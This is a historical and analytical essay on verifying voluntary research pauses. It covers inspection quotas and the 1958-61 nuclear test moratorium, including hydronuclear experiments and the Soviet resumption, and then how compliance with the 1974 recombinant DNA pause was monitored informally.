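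In January 1963 the Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko asked William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, for specific values linking the number of inspections to the number of seismic stations. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, Foster doubted that an exact relationship existed and added that political judgements were also involved. He objected to three inspections a year on practical grounds, because a government would have to save one until nearly the end of the year and would have only two to use before then. A quota covering several years would have eased that problem. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested such a quota to Khrushchev in April, in a letter printed in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department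 of State to the Embassy* (1963).

The US Senate influenced the number of inspections each side proposed more than seismology did. James Goodby, who worked on the American proposals, recalled in an interview published by ADST, a diplomatic oral-history association, that most of his colleagues doubted the Senate would ratify a treaty with three inspections but thought it might accept five. In a message for Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, the Soviet government called two or three a "substantial maximum" and said it had made the concession only to help the president get a treaty through Congress (State Department Office of the Historian, *Message From the Soviet Ministry of Foreign Affairs to the Soviet Ambassador*).

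### What seven visits could catch

Suppose there are 100 ambiguous events in a year and one of them is a test. Seven inspections chosen at random will reach it 7 per cent of the time. If five of the events are tests, the chance that all seven visits go to earthquakes is

(95/100) × (94/99) × (93/98) × … × (89/94) ≈ 0.69

so the inspectors reach at least one test about 31 per cent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for shorter lists of events.

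| Ambiguous events | 3 visits, 1 test | 7 visits, 1 test | 3 visits, 5 tests | 7 visits, 5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7% | 14% | 31% |
| 60 | 5% | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 20 | 15% | 35% | 60% | 92% |

Shortening the list helps more than adding visits. Three inspections among 20 events are about twice as likely to reach a single test as seven among 100. Even if analysts wrongly dismiss one test in five when cutting the list from 100 to 20, seven visits still have a 28 per cent chance of reaching a single test. Inspectors also do not have to choose events at random. In 1959 the statistician John Tukey was working out how to get the most from a limited number of visits, and American officials expected intelligence, such as reports of earth-moving, to improve the choice.

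All these figures assume that inspectors who reach the site of a test always recognise it. If they recognise it only half the time, the 92 per cent in the bottom row falls to 63. If they succeed one time in ten, which is closer to Brown's view, it falls to 16. The figures also assume that the test produces a signal strong enough to get onto the list, which a muffled test might not.

A 7 per cent risk of being caught would deter very few governments on its own. By the rule in the first section, the penalty would have to be more than 13 times the gain from an undetected test. The Kennedy administration answered that a single test was worth little and that monitors would detect a series. In the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), McNamara judges 6 or 8 to 10 inspections enough to rule out a significant test. If five of 60 events were tests,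 that many random inspections would have a 42 to 61 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, so his confidence presumably depended on choosing the sites well. But McCone, by then director of the CIA, thought the Soviet Union could carry out a useful series undetected if it planned carefully and spread the tests over several places.

### What else the inspectors would see

Soviet leaders said from the start that inspectors would be spies, and they had some grounds for suspicion. According to Burr and Montford, the belief that inspection would open up Soviet society strongly influenced American policy, and in January 1959 Eisenhower and his advisers discussed the value of getting "qualified observers" into the country. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. The message for Robert Kennedy compared the proposed aerial searches to U-2 flights.

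Khrushchev also had Soviet weakness to hide. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, had reached a similar conclusion after five hours of talks with him in July 1962. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on those talks quotes Thompson's view that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but probably cared more about concealing his relative weakness.

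The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this as a general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to judge compliance without endangering the rival's security. If no such level exists, both governments may carry on even if they would prefer to stop.

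The American proposal shows how hard it was to separate the two kinds of information. Stelle offered to let the host country exclude a sensitive defence installation from the search, but the host would have to send the other side a report identifying it as one.

Even so, fear of exposure does not fully explain the deadlock. Seven inspections a year, each covering an ellipse of 500 square kilometres, would have taken in 3,500 square kilometres, less than 0.02 per cent of Soviet territory. Khrushchev told Thompson that the Americans already knew where his few rocket bases were. If Moscow could tolerate three visits, it is hard to see what four more would have given away. The trade-off explains Moscow's general dislike of inspections well, along with its refusal to discuss how they would work. The argument over three or seven looks more like ordinary bargaining, made worse by Khrushchev's belief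 that he had already met the American demand.

Talks about placing sealed automatic seismographs on Soviet soil went somewhat better. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three, coincidentally much the same numbers as for inspections, but Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev that this difference was "fairly narrow". This is what one would expect from Coe and Vaynman's argument, because a sealed seismograph records ground shaking and little else.

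Agreements that did include inspections mostly fit the argument too. In December 1959, during the test-ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty, which lets its original members inspect any station in Antarctica at any time. Neither had military secrets there. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspections at listed bases and factories, so each government knew in advance which places it would have to open. New START, signed in 2010, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and the host could cover its warheads so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. An underground test ban was harder because inspectors would have had to go wherever the ground had shaken. But the 1987 treaty also came after a change of leadership in Moscow, and by then the Soviet Union was no longer hiding a small arsenal, so we cannot tell from it how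 much the careful procedures contributed to the agreement.

### A treaty without inspections

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow that he was withdrawing his offer of two or three inspections and would allow none. The envoys saw no point in arguing, according to another *Editorial Note* from the State Department Office of the Historian, and said they would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The negotiators had a text ten days later. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has no verification provisions because the negotiators assumed that each side could monitor those three environments from outside the other's territory.

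Even if the two sides had compromised on five inspections, the wider ban might still have failed. Richards and Zavales doubt that the ban had enough support in the Senate, whatever the number of inspections. The American military chiefs backed even the limited treaty only on condition that extensive underground testing continued. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

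The treaty did restrict underground tests in one way, by prohibiting any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. In January 1965 the United States collected debris from a Soviet underground test in the Far East. The Soviet ambassador denied that any had crossed the border. Moscow also thought the rule covered only radioactive particles, while Washington thought it covered gases as well. American tests leaked too. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" under which both governments kept such incidents out of the news. Detection worked in these cases, but neither government wanted to draw much attention to the results.

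### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

American scientists did eventually set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, but through a private arrangement. In August 1985 the Soviet Union, now led by Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that it could not verify a ban. In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. By July an American team was recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site, and it soon added two more stations in the region.

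Since 1963 Western governments had mostly monitored the test site from more than 2,000 kilometres away. Seismic waves are strongest within about 1,000 kilometres of their source, so the new stations could detect much smaller explosions there. The stations also measured background noise and how well the local rock carried high-frequency waves. Seismologists needed both measurements to work out what a permanent network inside the Soviet Union could detect.

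The recordings were limited evidence that the Soviet Union was keeping its word. They began almost a year after the halt did, and they were much less useful for detecting tests elsewhere in the country. Suppose the stations would have caught 95 per cent of tests at the Kazakh site, and distant instruments 30 per cent of tests anywhere else. Someone who initially put the chance of one secret test at 10 per cent could lower it to about half of one per cent if no test was detected and the Kazakh site was the only possible location. If the test was equally likely to have been there or elsewhere, they could lower it only to 4 per cent.

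The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and required the Americans to switch off their instruments during each test. While testing was halted, the instruments could reveal little except that the site was quiet. If they had stayed on during the tests, they would have helped the United States estimate the power of each bomb.

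## Who broke the nuclear moratorium, and how did it end?

Neither side was testing for most of the time they argued about inspections. But they had never agreed on the terms of the pause. Each government had announced its own intentions, and the announcements differed. Whether anyone broke the moratorium therefore depends on which government's announcement is used as the standard and when it was made.

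### Declarations that did not match

The Soviet Union stopped first, declaring an end to its own tests on 31 March 1958. It called on the United States and Britain to follow and reserved the right to resume if they did not. Both kept testing, and by Khrushchev's count the United States set off more than thirty explosions in the Pacific between late April and late July.

The American offer of 22 August was more limited. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*, Eisenhower (1958) promised to withhold tests for one year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Under a later agreement, he would extend the halt a year at a time, but only if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was progressing. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that the American and British governments would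 keep their word provided the Soviet Union set off no explosion that Western monitors could detect, so an unnoticed test would not have counted as a breach.

Khrushchev accepted 31 October as the date for talks but rejected the pause. Arkadev (1958), the acting Soviet representative at the United Nations, forwarded Khrushchev's reasons in *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. Khrushchev called a one-year suspension "completely meaningless" because preparing the next series took a year anyway. He wanted a permanent end to testing and said the Western tests had released the Soviet Union from its March promise.

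All three powers then hurried to test before the talks began. The Soviet Union tested intensively in the Arctic from late September, while the United States carried out its last series in Nevada. On 31 October, the day the talks opened, the Soviet Union sent the United Nations a statement that "emphatically rejects" the one-year suspension (Sobolev, 1958, *Letter Dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*). It claimed the right to go on testing until it had matched the number of American and British explosions since 31 March, about fifty of which were American.

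The Soviet Union conducted two more tests, the last on 3 November. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that the Soviet Union was still testing. On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that this relieved the United States "from any obligation under its offer". He continued the halt anyway, "for the time being", and asked Moscow to join it. No further Soviet tests followed.

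The Soviet tests in November broke the condition in Eisenhower's offer but not any Soviet promise, because Moscow had publicly rejected the pause and said it would keep testing. Eisenhower could have declared the moratorium over after a week, but he chose to treat the Soviet Union as having joined late.

### From a promise to a promise of notice

The Soviet government made its clearest pledge on 28 August 1959. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests*, it resolved not to resume nuclear explosions if the Western powers did not resume theirs. It would "be free of this pledge" only if they did.

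Four months later Eisenhower let the American promise lapse. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959), he complained that the talks had produced no satisfactory agreement and blamed the Soviet experts for refusing to take the seismic evidence seriously. He said the United States would consider itself free to test once the moratorium expired on 31 December, though it would announce its intention first. In the meantime it would continue "weapon research, development and laboratory-type experimentation".

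From January 1960, the United States was committed only to giving warning before it resumed testing, while the Soviet Union had said that it would not be the first to resume. Neither government had said how long a warning it would give. The two countries refrained from testing for 34 months, the last 20 of them without a formal American moratorium.

### Less than half a pound

Eisenhower's phrase about laboratory-type experiments covered a secret programme that was about to begin. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes the programme's history.

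A hydrogen bomb's trigger is a small fission bomb, in which chemical explosives squeeze uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction becomes uncontrolled. In early fission bombs, designers could keep the explosives and the nuclear material apart until the weapon was needed. Newer triggers were too compact for that, so an accident that set off the explosives at any one point might cause a nuclear explosion. In June 1959 two Los Alamos scientists, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that the result seemed to depend critically on which point went off first. Some designs that had passed their safety tests might therefore be unsafe. Four types of weapon that had entered service in 1958 were suspected of having this flaw. The military tightened the rules for handling them, and production of some stopped.

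Before the moratorium, the laboratory would have settled the question with nuclear tests. On 26 August 1959 it proposed instead to fire weapon assemblies containing far less nuclear material than an explosion needs. The first shot would contain so little that no nuclear reaction could occur. Each later shot would contain slightly more, until instruments detected neutrons beginning to multiply. The scientists could then estimate how the complete weapon would behave. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, insisted that the president understand exactly what he was approving. He wrote that his staff "must be confident that what they are being asked to do is honest".

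Eisenhower decided in September to go ahead with the experiments. In December McCone, at the Atomic Energy Commission, assured him that none would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. A message to Bradbury dated 31 December, the day the formal moratorium expired, confirmed the president's approval and said that this kind of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test".

Los Alamos conducted the first experiment on 12 January 1960 and eight more by 11 February, all 50 to 100 feet underground. It carried out 35 before the programme ended in 1961, and the Livermore laboratory conducted a smaller number in Nevada. Until April 1960, the largest nuclear energy release was equivalent to about a thousandth of a pound of explosive. The largest release of all, in June 1961, was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound, or about 180 grams, which is less than one five-millionth of a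 kiloton.

Thorn and Westervelt argue that an experiment becomes a nuclear explosion only when the nuclear material releases at least as much energy, gram for gram, as ordinary explosive does. None of these experiments came close to that standard, and only a few reached the point at which a chain reaction can sustain itself. Herbert Scoville, an opponent of nuclear testing, agreed that they were not bomb tests, although he wrongly believed that they had produced no nuclear yield. The experiments also led to a safer trigger for one of the suspect weapons. When a B-52 later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the explosive in a bomb of this type went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that without the new trigger a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely.

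Cochran and Paine (1995) take the opposite view in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, classing hydronuclear experiments as nuclear weapon tests with very small yields. They wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up seismometers in Kazakhstan. They found that at least one of the Los Alamos shots seems to have served the development of a low-yield battlefield warhead, a purpose unrelated to preventing accidents. The programme also produced data on how uranium and plutonium behave under pressure, and it kept a team of test scientists in practice. Thorn and Westervelt acknowledge these benefits, writing that the work restored some of the skills the laboratory needed when full testing resumed.

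Cochran and Paine's better argument is about where to set the limit once a ban allows any yield. In the late 1970s the Carter administration decided that a test-ban treaty should permit experiments with yields of up to 100 pounds, 250 times the Los Alamos record. By 1995 the United States was proposing a limit of four pounds, but Russia and France wanted to allow tests of between 10 and 200 tons. Cochran and Paine preferred to prohibit any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing nuclear material with explosives. They also cite Russian sources who say that the Soviet Union carried out numerous experiments with yields under 100 kilograms. Nobody had disclosed the dates, so it is unclear whether these took place during the moratorium.

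The officials had a good case based on the experiments' size. People wanted a test ban to stop fallout and the development of better bombs, and a release of 180 grams contributed very little to either. Their case on procedure was weaker, because Washington decided alone and in secret what its own promise meant, and kept an announcement ready in case it needed one. Other countries had no instruments that could have checked the decision. Eisenhower had promised to give notice before testing again. If these experiments were tests, he broke that promise two weeks after making it, and the Soviet Union could have claimed to be free of its pledge. Few people outside Los Alamos knew of the programme until 1976, when George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, described it in his memoirs.

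### A fourth country

France, which was not a party to the Geneva talks and had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union denounced the French tests as a cover for Western testing, and its negotiator, Semyen Tsarapkin, raised the accusation at the talks in March 1961. He said that the Americans and British were dragging out the talks to give their ally time, and hinted that France might be testing on their behalf.

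France fired its fourth shot in the Sahara on 25 April. Tsarapkin responded publicly that further French tests would put the Soviet Union in a position that "may compel it to resume", four months before it did so. The warning had some logic, since France was allied with the United States and Britain and nothing in the moratorium prevented it from sharing what it learned. But four explosions in fourteen months were a small programme, and there is no sign in the American records that anybody in Washington was relying on French results. The weapons laboratories complained throughout the moratorium that they were learning too little.

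### "Could have" and "did"

By 1961 many Americans suspected that the Soviet Union was testing in secret. Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the hydrogen bomb, said publicly that it had been testing steadily underground since the moratorium began. In June, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, asked the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, whether he thought so too. Rusk said it was difficult to know, and that a negative was always hard to prove. Gromyko replied that he was sure the Americans did not really believe the Soviet Union was testing.

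Kennedy referred the question to a group of scientists under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Its members included Bradbury, Hans Bethe and John Foster, the director of Livermore, who disagreed about whether the United States should test. According to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), the official American history of the period, the group told the president in early August that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret, but that there was no evidence that it had or had not. The group also concluded that the United States had no urgent technical reason to resume testing.

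An earlier panel, under James Fisk, had also reported that a country could hide tests underground or at high altitude with enough effort. Both findings were about *d*, the probability of detection, which was low for small underground explosions. They were not a reason to raise *p*, a government's initial suspicion. Teller's claim required separate evidence that the Soviet Union had actually hidden tests, and nobody produced any.

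Since instruments could not show whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly, the scientists considered what it could have gained by doing so. Carson Mark, who worked with Bradbury at Los Alamos, did not believe that the Soviet Union had been cheating. Even if it had, he thought, tests small enough to hide would not have allowed important changes in its strategic forces. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then on Kennedy's staff, noticed an inconsistency in the Livermore scientists' arguments. A year earlier they had described how easily the Soviet Union could develop weapons in muffled underground tests. Now they told Kennedy that underground testing was inadequate for the United States, and that it should test in the atmosphere as soon as possible.

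Teller's suspicion turned out to be wrong. The Soviet Union set off its first underground nuclear explosion on 11 October 1961, after it had openly resumed testing. It carried out no secret tests during the moratorium, unless some of the tiny undated experiments took place then.

Kennedy also asked the panel whether they would still favour resuming tests first if the Soviet Union was not cheating and an American return to underground testing would lead it to resume in the atmosphere. Foster said yes. Panofsky and Bradbury said no, and Bradbury added that the Soviet Union might overtake the United States if it tested in the atmosphere while the Americans stayed underground.

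### The last days of August

Both governments were by then under pressure to test. The American military chiefs had been urging it since February, and in a July Gallup poll more than twice as many people supported a unilateral return to testing as opposed it. At the end of July, Khrushchev told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that his own scientists were pressing him too, because they wanted to try out a 100-megaton bomb. He said he had cheered them up by telling them that the Americans would resume first and so free them to test, which was consistent with his 1959 pledge.

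In early August, Kennedy privately decided to prepare for underground tests, but not to carry any out until the world could see that he had done everything possible to get a treaty. On 13 August, East Germany began closing the border in Berlin. On 28 August, the American negotiator in Geneva made two new proposals, and the Soviet delegation immediately rejected them. The same day, the Soviet Union warned aircraft to stay out of an area over Siberia.

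The Soviet government announced by radio that it would resume testing at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August, already 31 August in Moscow. It cited Western threats over Germany and the series of French explosions. It also said that the United States was about to test underground and was only waiting for a pretext. This was close to the truth, though Kennedy had not yet decided to go ahead. The first Soviet explosion followed on 1 September.

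The National Academies calls the Soviet action a complete surprise. But according to an editorial note by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the American government knew of the announcement beforehand from intelligence and had begun drafting the reply that the White House issued two hours after the broadcast. Both accounts can be true if the intelligence arrived only shortly before the broadcast, as Kennedy's reaction suggests. His aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy was angry with the Soviet leaders for deceiving him and with himself for believing them.

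The foreword to Ogle's history counts 45 Soviet shots in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton, while the National Academies count 30 atmospheric tests in 60 days. American estimates of the largest explosion ranged from 57 to 63 megatons. No country could carry out such a series without preparation, and Khrushchev had said in 1958 that preparing one took a year. If this one did, preparations began in the autumn of 1960, before Kennedy took office and long before the Berlin crisis that the Soviet announcement gave as a reason. Even if preparation took much less than a year, it would have begun well before August.

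This does not prove that Khrushchev had decided to test by then. A government can prepare to test to keep the option open, and the Americans were doing the same on a smaller scale.

### The scramble in Nevada

On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests with no inspectors. The Soviet Union fired its second and third shots on the 4th and 5th. On the 5th Kennedy announced that the United States would resume testing underground, and he suggested the same day that it had no choice.

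He had little to resume testing with. William Ogle, who had led the test division at Los Alamos, describes how the organisation for testing in the Pacific shrank. At the end of 1958 the Army had about 1,000 people at Eniwetok, one of the Pacific atolls where the United States tested its bombs. A year later it had 20. In Ogle's words, an active proving ground had become "an almost useless piece of real estate". Officials had convinced themselves that the United States would never return to testing in the atmosphere, with or without an agreement. The joint military task force that ran the Pacific tests closed down on 30 June 1961, two months before it was needed.

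Nevada was in better condition, because seismic research and work on peaceful uses of nuclear explosions had kept contractors there. Most of the experienced staff had stayed with the laboratories. But the construction money had gone into tunnels, and Los Alamos wanted vertical shafts. It had four, each suitable for a test of about one kiloton. By the end of August, the Atomic Energy Commission had not authorised any drilling, because it feared publicity, and was still only planning to buy the cable that the scientists needed for their measurements. In early September, a blade cut one of the cables already at the site, and staff urgently needed another 10,000 feet.

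On 31 August General Betts, who directed the commission's weapons work, asked for a test by 14 September and said that meeting the date mattered more than collecting data. Bradbury replied that his senior staff unanimously thought the procedure "appears insane", because the Soviet Union had not yet resumed testing and might be luring the United States into going first. The first Soviet explosion settled that argument, and the United States followed with a small underground test in mid-September. The National Academies describes these early American tests as essentially a political reaction. The United States was not ready for a full atmospheric series until the spring of 1962, when it began a series of about 40 tests over the Pacific.

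Ogle's evidence on lost readiness is detailed, but he had spent his career running tests, and Foster, who wrote the foreword, had argued for resumption on Panofsky's panel. Still, Ogle doubts that keeping Eniwetok open would have produced more information or an earlier series, and he thinks the previous six months of planning made the September tests possible. Because of the moratorium, the United States went perhaps half a year without testing in the atmosphere while the Soviet Union was doing so.

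### A broken promise or an announced exit

Nobody had signed anything, so the Soviet Union broke no agreement when it resumed testing. Since the end of 1959 the United States had claimed the right to resume its own tests after announcing that it would. The Soviet Union announced its resumption about a day in advance, and no government had promised more notice than that.

It is harder to judge whether the Soviet Union broke its pledge of August 1959 not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. The United States and Britain had not tested. If "the Western powers" included France, the Soviet Union had been free to test since February 1960, but that reading is strained because France could not "resume" tests it had never begun. Peking Review's *A Test of Good Faith* (1959), a sympathetic account from the time, also took the pledge as a challenge to Washington and London. So the Soviet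 Union did break its public pledge. It did so openly, as Scoville had predicted in 1958, rather than through the hidden cheating that had worried the Americans for three years.

Kennedy complained mainly about the Soviet preparations. "The Soviet Union prepared to test while we were at the table", he said later that year. But neither side's declarations had mentioned preparations, and the Americans were preparing too. In June 1961 managers at the Nevada site charged work on weapons-test tunnels to Vela Uniform, the research programme on detecting underground explosions. Betts had warned that disclosure might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith. On 8 July reporters toured the site and reported that work was going ahead on two tunnel complexes for nuclear tests. A Soviet analyst could have correctly concluded from those stories that the Americans were getting ready to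 test, but they had not decided to do so.

That ambiguity limits what anyone can learn by watching preparations, but watching only for explosions is worse because it gives no warning. Western instruments detected no Soviet tests between November 1958 and the end of August 1961. That record was accurate, but it could not show that tests would resume on 1 September. A government that wants time to respond has to estimate how quickly its rival could start again, as well as whether it has started. That estimate requires evidence such as drilling, equipment orders, movements of test crews and closures of airspace. In 1961 the only one of these signs that the Soviet Union made public was the warning to aircraft, four days before the first shot.

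Another answer is to restrict the preparations themselves, which Sweden and several other governments favoured when they negotiated the 1996 treaty. Cochran and Paine thought a general ban would probably be unworkable and impossible to enforce, so they suggested a narrower rule against preparing a test site to contain or measure a nuclear explosion. The United States had done the opposite in 1963, when one of the safeguards that accompanied its ratification of the Limited Test Ban Treaty required it to stay ready to test in the environments where the treaty banned testing.

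## How was the pause on recombinant DNA research kept, and how did it end?

The nuclear powers could use instruments to monitor for each other's explosions. The biologists who paused some of their experiments in 1974 had no such instruments, because splicing DNA takes only a bench, a refrigerator and a few small tubes, and leaves nothing an outsider could detect from a distance. Any assurance they had that others were keeping the pause came mostly from knowing one another.

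### What the letter asked for

To splice DNA, a researcher first cuts it with an enzyme that recognises a particular short sequence. Some of these enzymes, such as EcoRI, leave ends that stick to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. The researcher can then mix DNA from two species, let the ends pair up and seal the joints with a second enzyme. To copy a foreign gene, the researcher usually joins it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and reproduce, and puts the plasmid into bacteria. The bacteria copy the gene as they multiply. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

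The first pause affected a single laboratory. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he dropped the experiment. Splicing then became much easier. Mertz and Ronald Davis discovered in 1972 that the enzyme EcoRI leaves sticky ends when it cuts DNA, and in 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used it to make a spliced plasmid that multiplied in *E. coli*. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Berg as saying that their method "made it possible for anybody to do anything".

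On 26 July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment. The eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer, Davis and James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA. The first type was making plasmids that might give a bacterial strain a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to produce toxins that it did not already have, or plasmids that combined resistance to medically useful antibiotics in ways not already found in nature. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

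The letter left researchers free to do a third kind of work, joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids or bacterial viruses. It recommended only that they weigh such plans carefully, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses.

The signatories admitted that they were worried about a potential danger and had little evidence of a real one. They wanted the pause to last until somebody had better evaluated the hazards or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. In their closing appeal they asked for less, only that "attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and that there was some resolution of the open questions. They gave no end date, but they asked for an international meeting early the next year, so a researcher who disliked the pause could expect a decision within months. Watson had suggested the meeting, partly to limit the delay.

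### What "universally observed" rests on

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says the pause was "universally observed". Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, use the same phrase, as does Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*. None gives any evidence. Berg led the call for the pause, and the biochemist Maxine Singer helped to organise the conference that ended it. The Library's account is part of its history of Berg's career, and the phrase may well have come from him, so the three statements probably count as one source. Cook-Deegan writes more cautiously that no violations of the voluntary phase "are known to have occurred".

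The difference matters because even a small risk in each laboratory adds up. Suppose that 100 laboratories could have done the work and each had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the pause. The chance that at least one broke it is 63 per cent. If half of all breaches are detected, and none has been detected so far, the chance that at least one occurred unnoticed is still about 40 per cent. The detection rate would have to be 90 per cent to lower that chance to 10 per cent.

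Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause or required them to report, but several features of the field made secret experiments harder to carry out or less worthwhile.

The field was small and well connected. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes a profession concentrated in the United States, with about half a dozen productive laboratories in Britain and others in Paris and elsewhere in Europe. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian 2025) shows that European biologists learned the letter's contents at meetings in Belgium and New York State up to two months before it was published.

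Researchers also depended on one another for materials. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, and people who wanted a plasmid often had to ask for one. These requests revealed their plans. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some came from scientists who intended to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg asked callers whether they had thought about the risks and found that they had not. Their requests helped persuade him that a pause was necessary. But requests were a limited way to check on the pause, because a laboratory that already had a plasmid could grow more of it without asking again.

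Most of the money for the research came from a few public bodies, chiefly the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Britain's Medical Research Council. The NIH even supported leading laboratories in Paris. A scientist caught breaking the pause could reasonably fear losing the next grant. But funders mostly know what applicants tell them, and a grant for studying viruses could pay for an experiment not mentioned in the application.

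Journals reduced the reward for cheating, since a paper describing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. But they published too slowly to expose one before the pause ended. Cohen and Boyer's first splicing experiment succeeded in March 1973 and appeared in print that November, while the whole pause lasted only seven months. Someone could have done a forbidden experiment in the autumn of 1974, waited for the pause to end and published it without saying exactly when they did it.

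News of a result could spread before it was published. Cohen had wanted to keep the 1973 result quiet until publication, but Boyer announced it at a conference in June. Even so, people could miss an experiment in their own building. In the summer of 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, began working with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*. Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg did not know about the experiment until it was finished, although Cohen's department was just down the hallway. Nobody had yet asked for a pause, so Morrow was not hiding a violation, and he presented the work to the department that October. But if Berg could miss an important experiment by his own student for several months, he could hardly have known what laboratories in Zurich or Edinburgh were doing.

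Rivals had the strongest reason to watch for breaches. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zurich, said in 1975 that a colleague had accused the Americans of creating "a situation of a closed shop". The colleague suspected that they had got the first interesting results and would probably go on exploring them while everyone else waited. Weissmann did not say that he believed this. Anyone who believed it had a motive to expose an American breach, but could also use it as an excuse to break the pause themselves.

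Physical evidence would not have helped much to show whether scientists kept the pause. After an earlier conference on laboratory safety in 1973, Berg had his staff's blood tested for antibodies to SV40, and all of them had been exposed. The tests could indicate how carefully the staff handled the virus, but not whether anyone had spliced it. Some of the exposure may also have come from outside work, because some early batches of polio vaccine had contained SV40 and many people who received the vaccine had antibodies to it.

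The best reason to think that scientists mostly kept the pause is that they had little to gain by breaking it. The pause was short and did not affect most of their work, and the researchers themselves were the most likely to catch a dangerous infection. This supports a low initial suspicion, *p*, of the leading academic laboratories, but it does not justify saying that scientists kept the pause universally.

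### Companies, a patent and a weapons programme

None of these informal checks worked well outside universities. A company could pay for its own research and had no need to publish it. Industry was already becoming interested. In May 1974 the *New York Times* described bacteria that might one day produce insulin, and the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg predicted that the technique might transform the pharmaceutical industry. Company representatives attended the conference that ended the pause (Cobb 2025, *Money and murder*). There is no evidence that any company did the forbidden experiments, and few had the skills. But a company's silence is weaker evidence that nothing happened than an academic's, because academics usually want people to know what they have done.

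Meanwhile, Stanford was preparing to profit from the technique. Niels Reimers, who managed the university's licensing, read the newspaper article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen submitted the details on 24 June 1974, a month before the letter he had signed appeared. The university filed the application that November, just before the deadline and in the middle of the pause.

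The patent filing did not break the pause, because it covered work that Cohen and Boyer had already published, but it looked bad. In February 1975 Reimers summarised the concern among Stanford's biochemists that the university was claiming the technique while advising other scientists to "go slow". Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked on the experiments, refused to sign statements that they were not co-inventors. Berg knew of the dispute and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Helling asked Cohen about the patent at the conference, but Cohen would not discuss it. Some participants had heard about it, but most learned only later. The scientists who might have exposed a forbidden experiment had kept an embarrassing but legitimate fact fairly quiet for months.

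Cohen later argued that the patent could improve safety, because Stanford would require companies that licensed it to follow the government's rules. In principle, this would have extended some control to private laboratories. Yi is sceptical and cites the commercial races that followed as evidence that nobody was effectively regulating the technology.

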